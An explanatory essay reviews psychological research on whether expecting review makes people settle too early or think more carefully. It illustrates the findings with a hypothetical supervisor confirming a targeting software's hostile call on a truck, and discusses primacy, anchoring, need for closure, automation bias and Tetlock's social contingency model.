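# Does Accountability Slow or Hasten Premature Commitment in Lethal-Force Decisions?

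## What does it mean for accountability to slow or hasten a decision to use force?

In the psychology of judgement, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a decision to someone who can approve, censure or punish. Soldiers who use lethal force face a good deal of it. Commanders debrief them, military lawyers read the record, and a criminal investigation may follow a death. Here, "after-action scrutiny" refers to all such reviews.

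The decision increasingly begins with a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that uses computer vision and merged sensor data to identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it in the war against Iran to give senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. Armed forces still expect a person, the supervisor, to exercise judgement before anyone fires, and she may later have to account for what she did.

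The prospect of review might make someone deciding whether to use force more careful, or it might push her early towards whichever answer is easiest to defend and keep her there. Psychologists have evidence for both effects. "Slow" and "hasten" can also refer to several different things that review could change.

### A supervisor at a console

Suppose a supervisor is watching the road to a military base at night. Software makes a hostile call, meaning that it classifies an approaching truck as an enemy target, and displays a confidence of 87 per cent. She has ninety seconds to confirm or reject the call. If she confirms it, a remote weapon fires. Before deciding, she can check live video from a drone or speak by telephone to a liaison officer who has the list of civilian deliveries due that night. She knows that the system logs what the software displayed, which sources she opened, what she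 chose and when.

This invented case leaves out much that real ones contain, such as a team, a chain of command and other trucks, but it is enough to define the terms.

### Kinds of accountability

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define accountability by who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022), in *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, list consequences from scornful stares to the loss of livelihood, liberty or life, and they count both unspoken and explicit expectations of having to justify oneself as accountability. So the log alone does not make the supervisor accountable, because she may believe that nobody reads it.

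Responsibility is separate from accountability. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software that screens job applicants, ties responsibility to the duty to complete a task and accountability to the obligation to explain the result. It also points out that people can feel less responsible when they share a task with an automatic system, much as they do when they share it with colleagues. The supervisor could therefore be fully accountable for the truck and still feel that the decision was mostly the software's.

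The timing of accountability matters a great deal. Under pre-decisional accountability, a person knows about the review before she sees the evidence or takes a position, like the supervisor who knows about the log when the truck appears. Under post-decisional accountability, she learns of the review, or has to satisfy it, after taking a position. The supervisor can move from the first situation to the second within the ninety seconds. Once she has told her commander over the radio that the truck looks hostile, she already has a position to defend when the liaison officer's information arrives.

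It also matters who reviews the decision. A known audience is one whose preferences the decision-maker knows or can guess, such as a colonel who lost two soldiers to a truck bomb last month and has no patience with hesitation. An unknown audience is one whose preferences she cannot guess, such as a panel of outsiders who change from case to case.

Finally, accountability differs in what reviewers judge. Under process accountability, they judge how she reached the decision, for instance whether she used both sources in the time she had. Under outcome accountability, they judge how it turned out, for instance whether there was a bomb in the truck. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, see a danger in each. Process rules can become ritual, so that a supervisor opens both sources because the log records it but takes in neither. Outcome rules can punish people for things they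 could not have known.

In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), psychologist Philip Tetlock said that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical. They must expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A supervisor who answers to a commander whose opinions are well known does not meet these conditions.

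### Ways of settling too early

Premature commitment means settling on one reading of a situation before using the available evidence and time, and then resisting revision. The supervisor commits prematurely if she decides after ten seconds that the truck is hostile and, when the liaison officer mentions a late water delivery, explains the delivery away. She could also settle too early on the view that the truck is harmless. Because the definition depends on what is available, a person who has seen everything she could have seen in ten seconds has not been premature, however quickly she decided.

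One of several better-known tendencies that contribute to this is the primacy effect, in which people give early information more weight than later information of equal value. If the supervisor would have rejected the call had the liaison officer spoken first, then the order of the evidence determined the decision. *Need for Closure Moderates the Break in the Message Effect* similarly proposes that readers of a crime report who classify a man as a rapist based on the headline ignore later details suggesting that no rape took place.

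Anchoring is staying too close to a starting value, which here is 87 per cent. The supervisor sees nothing suspicious on the video and lowers her estimate to 80 per cent, when the video alone should have lowered it to 50.

Need for closure is the desire for a definite answer, whatever that answer is. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, treat it both as a stable trait and as a state that circumstances can induce. They divide it into an urge to reach an answer as soon as possible, which they call seizing, and an urge to keep it for as long as possible, which they call freezing. At the end of a twelve-hour shift, the supervisor wants to settle what the truck is and not reopen the question. *Search for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better* notes that time pressure also strains the mental capacity needed to weigh evidence, so the ninety-second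 limit can do harm in a second way.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence. If the supervisor fires on a water truck because the software marked it hostile, she makes a commission error. If she overlooks a second vehicle because the software did not mark it, she makes an omission error. The effect can be large among trained people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the inexperienced. People can also commit prematurely by rejecting good machine advice, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of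 the American warship Vincennes, whose crew, they say, rejected a correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

### Time, evidence, threshold and revision

Saying that review slows a decision-maker down can mean four things. She may take more time, seek more or better evidence, raise her decision threshold (the probability of a real threat above which she confirms), or stay more willing to revise her first reading of the situation. These changes do not necessarily occur together.

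A supervisor might have ninety seconds to confirm or reject a truck as a target. On Monday she spends eighty-five seconds searching the drone video for anything like a weapon, finds a long shape under a tarpaulin, and confirms. She never calls the liaison officer, whose list is the one source likely to settle the question. On Tuesday, with a similar truck, she calls him at once, learns that the truck is bringing water, and rejects it after twenty seconds. Judged by time alone, Monday's decision would look more careful.

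On Wednesday she does exactly what she did on Monday and ends up just as sure. But that morning she read about an inquiry into a wrongful strike, so she requires near certainty and rejects the call. Her answer has changed even though she has the same evidence. On Thursday she thinks "hostile" within ten seconds, but she rings the liaison officer anyway and changes her mind. She formed an early opinion but did not commit to it.

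The threshold deserves a little arithmetic, because it is the easiest of the four to mistake for good judgement. Let *p* be the probability that the truck is a real threat, *F* the cost of firing on a harmless truck and *M* the cost of holding fire against a real attack, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Confirming has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Confirming is the cheaper choice when

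*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 4/5, or 80 per cent. A supervisor who accepts the software's 87 per cent estimate will therefore confirm the call, though she should accept the estimate only if testing has established that about 87 in 100 such calls are right. If the prospect of prosecution makes a wrongful strike feel nine times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold rises to 90 per cent and she rejects the same call on the same evidence. If the stern colonel instead makes a missed attack feel as bad as a wrongful strike, the threshold drops to 50 per cent.

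Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory, which treats how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case and how much evidence they need before saying "yes" as separate things. They imagine three forecasters who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm on weak signs, another only on overwhelming ones, and the third weighs false alarms and misses equally, so they make different mistakes despite their equal skill. Tetlock and Mellers argue that unless accountability changes how people process information, or what information they process, it can only change the mix of errors. Wrong confirmations could therefore fall after a new review procedure while missed attacks rise.

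Time is also an imperfect measure. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied premature closure, the early acceptance of a diagnosis. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students twelve written cases, some with a striking detail that pointed to the wrong disease. When the detail came at the start, the average accuracy score was 0.11, against 0.27 without it, and students read faster, at 0.44 seconds a word against 0.49. When it came at the end, accuracy also fell, to 0.17, but reading time did not differ significantly from cases without the detail. The students may have made up their minds early and then skimmed, or, as Al Essa and colleagues concede, they may have read on only to confirm what they already thought. The instructions also told everyone to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which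 may have enlarged the effect.

Accountability hastens premature commitment when it leads the supervisor to decide on less of the evidence available to her, or makes her less willing to change her mind afterwards, however long the decision takes. It slows premature commitment when it does the reverse. A change in her threshold for using force does neither, though it may save lives or lead to more deaths.

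### Why the answer is not obvious, and where evidence comes from

In experiments, people who expect to justify a judgement to someone whose views they do not know consider the evidence more fully and hold less tightly to first impressions. People who know what the reviewer thinks tend to move towards that view, and people who have already taken a position spend their effort defending it. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) described both findings and proposed that circumstances decide which one appears. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the later research and also treated the effect as conditional, asking when accountability reduces a bias, when it makes no difference, and when it makes things worse. A military supervisor may meet the conditions for both findings within the same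 minute and a half.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies accountability among serving supervisors who confirm machine calls, real or simulated. The existing studies differ in how closely they resemble that situation.

Investigated military incidents come closest to the setting in question, with real crews, real weapons and sometimes a machine's classification on the screen. But investigators reconstruct decisions after they have gone wrong and seldom examine the ones that went right, and nobody can rerun an incident to see what the same crew would have done without the prospect of review. Police data cover many cases rather than a single incident, and the consequences are real. But officers usually face the suspect in person, and no software has classified him first. A count of shootings also doesn't show whether officers looked more carefully or only raised their threshold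 for shooting.

The closest experiment on lethal force did not involve a machine. Schori-Eyal and colleagues asked 73 Israeli students whether to shoot the suspect in each of eight written scenarios based on real incidents. Students who expected to be interviewed about their reasons chose to shoot less often than those who were promised anonymity. The researchers then gave similar scenarios to 157 active-duty soldiers and officers, after asking some of them to write about their own past debriefings. On the main measure of caution, the debriefing group did not differ significantly from the others. A tendency towards caution appeared only among soldiers who expected to feel little shame over civilian deaths, and it was statistically marginal (p = 0.07). The researchers acknowledge that remembering a debriefing is a weaker manipulation than expecting one. The scoring is also a problem because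 it treated shooting as a mistake in seven of the eight scenarios, so a person who never shot would have scored almost perfectly. Participants had no further source to consult, so the study can at most measure their threshold for shooting.

Studies of people working with machines have the opposite gap. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to sort aircraft into friendly and enemy. The cadets then received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and confirmed or changed their answer. This closely resembles the supervisor's task, and the cadets are future officers. When the algorithm was wrong on the easier rounds, the estimated chance that a cadet followed it was 8.3 per cent, against 18.2 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education.

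Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, but this figure is an uncertain measure of their unwillingness to revise. It is based on 516 trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with algorithmic advice combined, so it probably includes many rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and had nothing to change. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of accountability, because no cadet had more reason than another to expect a review.

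Laboratory studies of accountability are the furthest in subject matter from decisions to use lethal force. Their participants are mostly students, who judge criminal cases, personalities or political questions, with no weapons or machines involved. But because the experimenters randomly chose who would have to justify their judgements, these studies can provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect.

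## Does expecting to justify a judgement weaken first impressions?

The experiments that favour accountability grew partly out of a theory about why people stop thinking. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) proposed that the primacy effect, ethnic stereotyping and anchoring all come from epistemic freezing, in which someone who has reached a judgement becomes less aware of other plausible explanations and of evidence against her own. They expected time pressure to strengthen freezing. Fear of evaluation should weaken it, they thought, because a person who thinks others may find her judgement wrong has a reason to keep looking.

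Kruglanski and Freund ran three experiments, one on each error, with 200 high-school students and 144 female teacher trainees, of Ashkenazi or Sephardi origin. Fear of evaluation is not quite the same as accountability, since a student can dread a poor mark without having to explain an answer. But Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, describes the manipulation as accountability instructions, which he and Freund designed to make people aware of what they risked by settling too soon. The time pressure instead drew attention to the benefits of a quick answer.

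Experimenters usually measure primacy by giving participants the same facts about a person in different orders. If those who read the good facts first think better of the person than those who read the bad facts first, the early facts have had too much influence. In the first experiment, this effect was larger under time pressure and smaller when participants expected to justify their judgements.

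In the anchoring experiment, participants judged how likely it was that several events would all happen, or that at least one of them would. People tend to start from the chance of a single event and adjust too little. If seven independent events each have a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all seven happen is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, but someone who starts from 90 will guess too high. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent, and someone who starts from 10 will guess too low. Time pressure generally made both errors worse, and accountability reduced them.

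The supervisor watching the road faces this kind of problem. The truck might be a threat only if the software has matched it to the right vehicle, it is carrying explosives, and the driver means to attack the base. If each is 90 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. If her threshold is 80 per cent, she should reject the call, but if her estimate stays close to 90 per cent, she will confirm it.

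### When time is short

Kruglanski and Freund also predicted how the two pressures would combine, which matters a great deal to someone with ninety seconds. They expected time pressure to have a greater effect on freezing when people feared evaluation than when they did not. Let *P* stand for the size of the primacy effect. The prediction is then

*P*(hurried, evaluated) − *P*(unhurried, evaluated) > *P*(hurried, not evaluated) − *P*(unhurried, not evaluated).

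Moving the terms around gives an equivalent statement:

*P*(unhurried, not evaluated) − *P*(unhurried, evaluated) > *P*(hurried, not evaluated) − *P*(hurried, evaluated).

The left side is now how much fear of evaluation reduces primacy when people have time, and the right side is how much it does so when they are in a hurry. So the prediction implies that accountability helps less when time is short.

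Expecting evaluation could reduce the primacy effect much less in hurried people than in unhurried people. In an invented example, unhurried people have a primacy effect of 2 points when nobody will evaluate them and 0.5 when somebody will, while hurried people have effects of 3 and 2.5. Haste then adds more to the effect when people expect evaluation (2 points) than when they don't (1 point), as predicted. But evaluation reduces the effect by 1.5 points in unhurried people and only 0.5 in hurried people.

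Time pressure plausibly reduces checking more in people who fear evaluation, because people who don't will probably settle early even without a deadline. But when Kruglanski summarised the primacy and anchoring experiments in 2004, he gave the separate effects of time pressure and accountability but not their combined effect. The interaction is therefore best treated as a prediction, and it should not reassure a supervisor who relies on accountability to keep decisions careful under time pressure.

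### Other ways of producing haste and care

Two years later, Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen repeated the primacy experiment three times with different manipulations in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985). If the theory is right, anything that makes people want a definite answer should strengthen first impressions, and anything that makes them fear a mistake should weaken them.

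| Experiment | What encouraged an early answer | What made people fear a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Kruglanski and Freund, on primacy | Time pressure | Expecting evaluation |
| Freund and colleagues, first | Having to give one overall judgement instead of several separate ones | The possible cost of a mistake to the person they judged |
| Freund and colleagues, second | Time pressure | The same possible cost |
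| Freund and colleagues, third | Having to give one overall judgement | Expecting evaluation |

All three repetitions supported the theory, and two of the manipulations resemble the supervisor's situation. She has to give one overall judgement, to confirm or reject, and in the experiments that kind of demand strengthened the influence of early information. But a mistake could kill the driver, and the prospect of harm to the person being judged weakened first impressions even when the experimenters did not vary evaluation. Anyone who takes the driver's life seriously may already exercise some of the care that review might produce. If so, adding review would change less than the laboratory results suggest, because students judging a stranger on paper have little reason to fear causing harm.

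### Why the warning has to come first

Philip Tetlock suspected that the best way to prepare to defend a view is to look for objections to it before anyone else can raise them. He called this pre-emptive self-criticism.

Tetlock's 1983 experiment used a mock murder trial and varied the order of the evidence to test whether order affected participants' judgements. Some participants learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their conclusions, some learned this only afterwards, and others never expected to justify anything. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that accountability eliminated the primacy effect and improved people's memory of the evidence. But according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a later essay by Tetlock, the benefit appeared only among participants who knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence.

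A warning given just before the answer worked less well than one given at the start, so the early warning must have changed how people took in the evidence. If accountability had only made people choose their answers more carefully at the end, the two warnings should have worked about equally well. Someone who reads damning testimony first may take a later alibi as a lie, and remember it as one by the time she hears that she must justify her view. The better recall among accountable participants fits this explanation, as does a remark by Tetlock and colleagues that accountability made people more willing to attend to all the evidence and to change a first impression when something contradicted it.

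Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, found the same pattern in a task whose answers they could check. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and predicted how the same people had answered 16 more. One group believed all its responses would be anonymous. Another was told before seeing the first set of answers that it would have to justify its predictions, and a third was told this after seeing them. Only the group told beforehand formed more complex impressions of the people, predicted their answers more accurately, and reported confidence that better matched its accuracy.

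The improvement in accuracy matters because a smaller primacy effect does not guarantee a better judgement; a person could give equal weight to early and late evidence and still misread all of it. The improvement suggests that an early warning can help people tell one case from another, which a change of threshold cannot do. Tetlock and Boettger add that more complex thinking accounted statistically for the gains in both accuracy and confidence. Judging answers to a personality test is very different from judging a truck on a dark road, but in both tasks the judgement can be wrong.

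The late groups also complicate the distinction between pre-decisional and post-decisional accountability. They were warned after seeing the evidence but before declaring a view, so they had no public position to defend. A private impression was apparently enough to make the warning useless. The supervisor may be in a similar state ten seconds after the software marks the truck, even if she has pressed nothing and told nobody what she thinks. She knows about the log beforehand, like the group that benefited. But if she gives it little thought until the liaison officer sounds worried and she realises that lawyers will read it, her warning has in practice come late.

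### Fatigue

The supervisor at the end of a twelve-hour shift is tired as well as hurried. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) found that people who had just sat a long university final exam formed impressions more strongly biased towards early information than people who were not tired. The difference disappeared when participants had to account for their impressions.

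Each psychology student played a personnel manager judging a job candidate. The experimenters randomly assigned students to do this before a normal class, after one, or after the examination. Before judging, the students could choose what to read from a list that included a CV, references, transcripts and a personal statement, and which gave the number of pages in each. Students with a higher need for closure asked for fewer pages, and those who expected to justify their judgement asked for more.

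Of these results, this one comes closest to the second sense in which review might slow a supervisor down, by leading her to seek more evidence. Participants in the murder trial were given the evidence, but here they had to ask for it, as the supervisor must telephone the liaison officer. However, the page count measured only how much they wanted to read, and a long personal statement could add more pages than a short, decisive reference.

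This experiment's result seems to conflict with Kruglanski and Freund's prediction, which is puzzling because both concern conditions that encourage people to settle early. Kruglanski and Freund expected time pressure to matter more to people who feared evaluation, so accountability should help hurried people least. Webster and colleagues found that fatigue mattered only to people who were not accountable, so accountability helped tired people most.

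A possible explanation is that fatigue and deadlines limit people in different ways. A tired student finds it more work to read another reference, but she can still read it if she has a good enough reason, and accountability gives her one. A deadline can leave her no time to read it, however good her reason. If this is right, accountability should help the supervisor more in the eleventh hour of a quiet shift than in the last twenty seconds before a truck reaches the gate. Nobody who proposed either result tested them against each other, so this remains a conjecture.

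### What accountability changes in the mind

Kruglanski's explanation is that accountability makes people afraid of being wrong, which he calls fear of invalidity, and that this fear works against the need for closure. People weigh the relief of having an answer against the consequences of having a bad one, and accountability makes them give those consequences more weight.

Related experiments fit this account, although most of them made people careful by means other than accountability. In one, described in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, Mayseless and Kruglanski flashed barely visible digits on a screen and let participants look as often as they liked. Participants looked the fewest times if they had been told that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions, and the most if they had been told to be accurate and promised extra credit for identifying nine digits out of ten. A supervisor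 makes a similar choice when deciding how often to replay a few seconds of poor video.

The same motive affects what people look for. Kruglanski and Mayseless asked participants to decide whether someone belonged to a certain profession, such as architecture. People with a high need for closure preferred to ask about typical features of an architect, like creativity and an interest in visual beauty. Those who wanted to avoid closure preferred questions that would distinguish an architect from, say, a painter, who is probably also creative. When the supervisor searches the video for anything like a weapon, she is looking for a typical feature, but a long shape under a tarpaulin could as easily be pipes. The liaison officer's list is more likely to distinguish a weapon from pipes.

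People who consider fewer alternatives also tend to feel surer of the one they choose. Kruglanski reports this from studies that used time pressure, noise and dull tasks to raise people's need for closure. So a supervisor who tells an inquiry that she was certain may have felt that way because she considered few alternatives.

The other explanation is that tired people rely on early information because they have less attention left for what comes later, and that accountable people put more effort into taking in the evidence. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that depleted capacity could explain their fatigue result without invoking a need for closure. Tetlock's timing results also fit this explanation, because extra effort can only help while there is evidence left to absorb. But they do not rule out Kruglanski's, because someone who settled on an answer before the warning may not reconsider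 it even when she becomes afraid of being wrong.

The difference matters most when the supervisor is willing to think harder but unable to. A 1998 experiment by Ditto and colleagues, which Kruglanski also describes, shows how that can happen. Men read an evaluation of themselves that they believed a female participant had written. When it was unflattering, they allowed for the fact that the experimenter had told her to write about their bad points. They were not accountable to anyone, but they had an obvious motive to find an excuse. When they had to count letters while reading, they stopped making this allowance, presumably because they lacked the attention rather than the motive. A supervisor following three other tracks and listening to a radio might lose the benefit of accountability in the same way.

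### Too much evidence

Accountable people use more of the information in front of them, which can help or harm their judgement. Tetlock and Boettger demonstrated the harm with 160 undergraduates. Each read about a student and predicted his grades, and read about a psychotherapy patient and judged how likely he was to be a child abuser. Some participants received only useful evidence, such as whether the student studied 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also received details that people in earlier tests had rated as worthless for predicting grades, such as that he played tennis three or four times a month or that his friends thought him honest. Participants could ignore whatever they did not find useful.

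Irrelevant details tend to make predictions less extreme, a bias known as the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability made this bias worse, as participants who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to the irrelevant details. The researchers concluded that accountability had led people to use a wider range of information without making them better at judging what was useful.

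The accountable participants paid attention to all the evidence, whether or not it was relevant. Tetlock and Boettger designed the experiment to test whether they were merely hedging, since a moderate prediction is easier to defend than an extreme one. If accountable people hedge, their predictions should be more moderate whatever evidence they have. But when participants received additional evidence that was relevant, the accountable ones responded to it more strongly than the others did.

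At the console, this could lead to deaths by pushing the supervisor's estimate too low or too high. Suppose testing has shown that the software behind the 87 per cent estimate is reliable. The supervisor then notices on the video that the truck is blue, that one headlight is dimmer than the other and that the driver has his window down. If these details are equally common among harmless and hostile trucks, her estimate should stay at 87. If she lets them pull it down to 78, she falls below her 80 per cent threshold and rejects a call that she ought to have confirmed, though her log would look conscientious. If the reliable evidence had instead come from the liaison officer and lowered her estimate, the same details could dilute that evidence and bring the estimate back up.

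The supervisor's case also differs from a primacy experiment, in which the early facts deserve no more weight than the late ones and any extra weight is an error. A machine's call comes first, but it may also be the best evidence she has. If accountability leads her to treat it as just one item among many, that is an improvement only when the machine is less reliable than it looks. The experiments on automation address how accountable people actually treat machine advice.

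### How solid the laboratory findings are

Much of the evidence that accountability weakens first impressions comes from Kruglanski, Tetlock and their collaborators. Kruglanski is an author of every replication of the 1983 primacy result that he lists in his book, and the murder trial and personality prediction studies are both Tetlock's. Tetlock and colleagues do mention three other teams that reported similar results, in work published between 1978 and 1983. Some studies also used small groups. The dilution study had only 10 undergraduates in each condition, which was common at the time but leaves a good deal of room for chance.

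A second difficulty is that primacy does not always occur, and accountability can remove a bias towards early evidence only if there is one. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, tested a claim that criminal trials suffer from the opposite bias, recency, in which the latest evidence counts for too much. He kept the structure of a real trial and found primacy instead. Simulated jurors gave the most guilty verdicts when the strongest prosecution witnesses and testimony came first. But later experiments on criminal evidence, including some with law students, have found recency. If the supervisor is prone to recency, the danger is that the liaison officer's call at the eightieth second might sway her too much, rather than that she committed too early.

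Working professionals may also respond differently. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy among real account, research and creative staff from several agencies. Accountability had considerably different effects there than in the laboratory. Managers did not always emphasise the most accurate information and sometimes favoured whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to. They knew those people's interests, a condition that differs from the unknown audience in Tetlock's work and has its own body of evidence, but almost everyone with a job works under it.

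### From the student to the supervisor

The participants in these experiments were in a very different position from a supervisor with a remote weapon, most obviously in how much time they had. Tetlock and Boettger gave people five minutes to think about each description after reading it. The supervisor has ninety seconds to look, think, telephone and decide. Pre-emptive self-criticism takes time because she has to imagine what a critic might say and then check whether it would be right. She could do this once or twice in ninety seconds, but only if she starts early. Kruglanski and Freund's experiment is more relevant because they put people under time pressure, but they did so by encouraging quick answers and may not have left people as short of time as she is.

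In most of the experiments, the researchers also gave participants all the evidence to read, so accountability could improve only how they weighed it. In the hiring study, participants had to request documents, and accountability improved their search as well. That gives some reason to think supervisors who expect review will telephone liaison officers more often, provided that a call does not use up most of their available time.

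Nobody's life depended on the students' answers, and it is hard to say how real danger would change the effect of accountability. Danger may make a supervisor careful even without reviewers, so that accountability adds little. It may also make her afraid for her colleagues at the gate, which gives her a reason to prefer one particular answer. The theory treats this as a different motive from wanting any answer at all. Kruglanski argues that people who want a particular conclusion stop looking once the evidence favours it and keep searching when it does not. The experiments on accountability and primacy gave participants no reason to prefer one conclusion over another.

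Lastly, the students in the laboratory formed their own first impressions from facts about a person or a defendant, whereas the supervisor receives a conclusion, the word "hostile" and a percentage, before she has looked at anything. An experiment by Webster in 1993 suggests that this difference could matter a good deal. People usually assume that what someone says reflects his real opinions, even when circumstances forced him to say it, and a higher need for closure makes this error worse. But when Webster arranged the task so that circumstances were the first explanation to come to mind, a high need for closure made people overrate circumstances instead. People froze on whichever idea reached them first, and the supervisor's first idea usually comes from the software.

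## When does accountability produce conformity or entrenchment instead?

In most of the experiments in which accountability weakened first impressions, participants could not guess their reviewer's views and had not yet told anyone their own. But the supervisor at her console may know the colonel's opinions well, and she may have called the truck hostile over the radio a minute ago. Tetlock's social contingency model is a theory of how people respond in each of these situations. In *An accountability account*, a review of research on accountability at work, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) consider it by far the most influential theory in the field.

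### Three ways of coping with a reviewer

The model assumes that people want the approval of whoever judges them and avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who knows the reviewer's opinion and has not taken a position can win approval by agreeing with the reviewer, without the work of weighing the arguments. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. When people use it to avoid blame, the result is defensive conformity.

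People who don't know what the reviewer thinks cannot simply adopt the reviewer's view. They have to imagine objections from several directions and prepare for all of them, which is called pre-emptive self-criticism. People who have already taken a position would seem to lack conviction if they agreed with the reviewer or admitted doubts, so they put most of their effort into finding reasons why they were right. This is called defensive bolstering.

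Suppose the supervisor has not yet said anything about the truck. If she will answer to the colonel who lost two soldiers to a truck bomb, the model predicts that she will lean towards firing. If she will answer to a panel of strangers, it predicts that she will consider what they might object to, which may lead her to phone the liaison officer. If she has already told the colonel that the truck is hostile, it predicts that she will spend the remaining seconds looking for evidence in the video that she is right, whoever the reviewer is.

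People can also mix these strategies. They might guess a stranger's opinion and shift slightly towards it while still preparing for objections, or they might think hard about a known reviewer's opinion and come to share it.

Researchers had already found each reaction separately. For example, negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, probably because they did not want to look weak. Tetlock and colleagues proposed that the reaction depends on whether people know the reviewer's views and whether they have already committed themselves, then varied both in one experiment.

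### Thinking before and after taking a position

Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 participants about four controversial policies: racial quotas in university admissions and hiring, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. They promised one group anonymity. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this partner's views, while others were told that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

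The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Some participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts before rating the policies, while others rated the policies first.

Two coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who called the death penalty barbaric and saw nothing more to discuss scored 1. One who thought that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3. To score 5, a participant had to connect such considerations, for instance by supporting the death penalty only for vicious crimes where guilt was beyond doubt. Nobody scored 7. The table gives the average complexity scores and attitudes. Attitudes were also measured from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

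| Expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, policies rated first | Attitude, thoughts written first | Attitude, policies rated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Answering to a stranger raised the complexity of participants' thoughts from 1.56 to 2.05 when they wrote those thoughts before rating the policies, but lowered it from 1.64 to 1.39 when they had already rated them. These changes are small on a seven-point scale, but most people scored near the bottom, where one point separates an answer that sees only one side from one that at least hints at another.

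Everyone in the accountable groups learned about the conversation before taking any position, so their accountability was pre-decisional by the definition used here. It still made thinking simpler among those who rated the policies first, so knowing about a review in advance is not enough to prevent that effect. The supervisor knows about the log long before the truck appears, but if the colonel asks her over the radio whether the truck is hostile and she answers at once, she resembles those participants.

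Participants who rated the policies anonymously and then wrote down their thoughts showed no simpler thinking than those who wrote first (1.64 against 1.56). Tetlock and colleagues had expected a private commitment to narrow people's thinking by itself, because people like to feel consistent, but it had a measurable effect only when they also expected to explain themselves. This counts against the hope that review will keep a supervisor open-minded after forming an early opinion.

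The experiment did not test whether people would refuse to change their minds. Nobody received new evidence after rating the policies, so the researchers could see participants preparing a defence but not whether they would have stuck to it when faced with contrary evidence. A second measure, how one-sided the thoughts were, gave weaker support. Accountability after a commitment made thoughts significantly more one-sided only among those who expected a liberal partner, where the share of thoughts on the dominant side rose from 0.86 to 0.92.

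Participants who scored high on social anxiety showed both effects more strongly. They thought in more complex ways when they could prepare for a stranger, and in simpler ways when they had to defend a stated position to a conservative. These findings were exploratory and came from groups of about 40, and most of the researchers' other predictions about personality failed. But the findings fit the idea that worry about a reviewer strengthens whichever reaction the circumstances favour. If so, making a supervisor more anxious about review would help only before she commits to a position.

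### Is conformity quick and thoughtless?

Participants also moved towards their partner's views when they knew them. Among those who wrote their thoughts first, the average attitude was 4.80 with no accountability, 5.49 when they expected a liberal partner, and 4.37 when they expected a conservative one. The shift towards the conservative was smaller, perhaps because most participants were liberal and found it harder to move that way.

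When participants rated the policies first, these shifts disappeared. The averages for the liberal and conservative partners were 4.71 and 4.67, and the differences among the four groups fell far short of statistical significance. This result fits the model poorly. If people automatically agree with the reviewer to save effort, they should do so whether or not they have had time to think, and perhaps more readily when they haven't.

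Tetlock and colleagues concluded that, at least in this study, people conformed because of how they thought before the conversation. Those who had five minutes to prepare tried to see the issues as their partner would, and this drew their own views in the same direction. As evidence, the shifts became much smaller, though they did not disappear, when the researchers statistically controlled for how many liberal and conservative thoughts people had written down.

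That statistical result is weak evidence by itself, because the thoughts might have followed the decision. A participant who immediately decided to please a liberal partner would probably also have written down liberal thoughts. The effect of the order is harder to explain this way, because such a participant should have been just as ready to please the partner when the ratings came first.

This suggests that ninety seconds may be too short for the supervisor to talk herself into the colonel's opinion from scratch, but she already knows his views. The participants learned about their partner's politics during the experiment, whereas she may have eaten lunch with the colonel for months. She has had plenty of time to come to see trucks as he does, and she already holds that view when the software makes its call.

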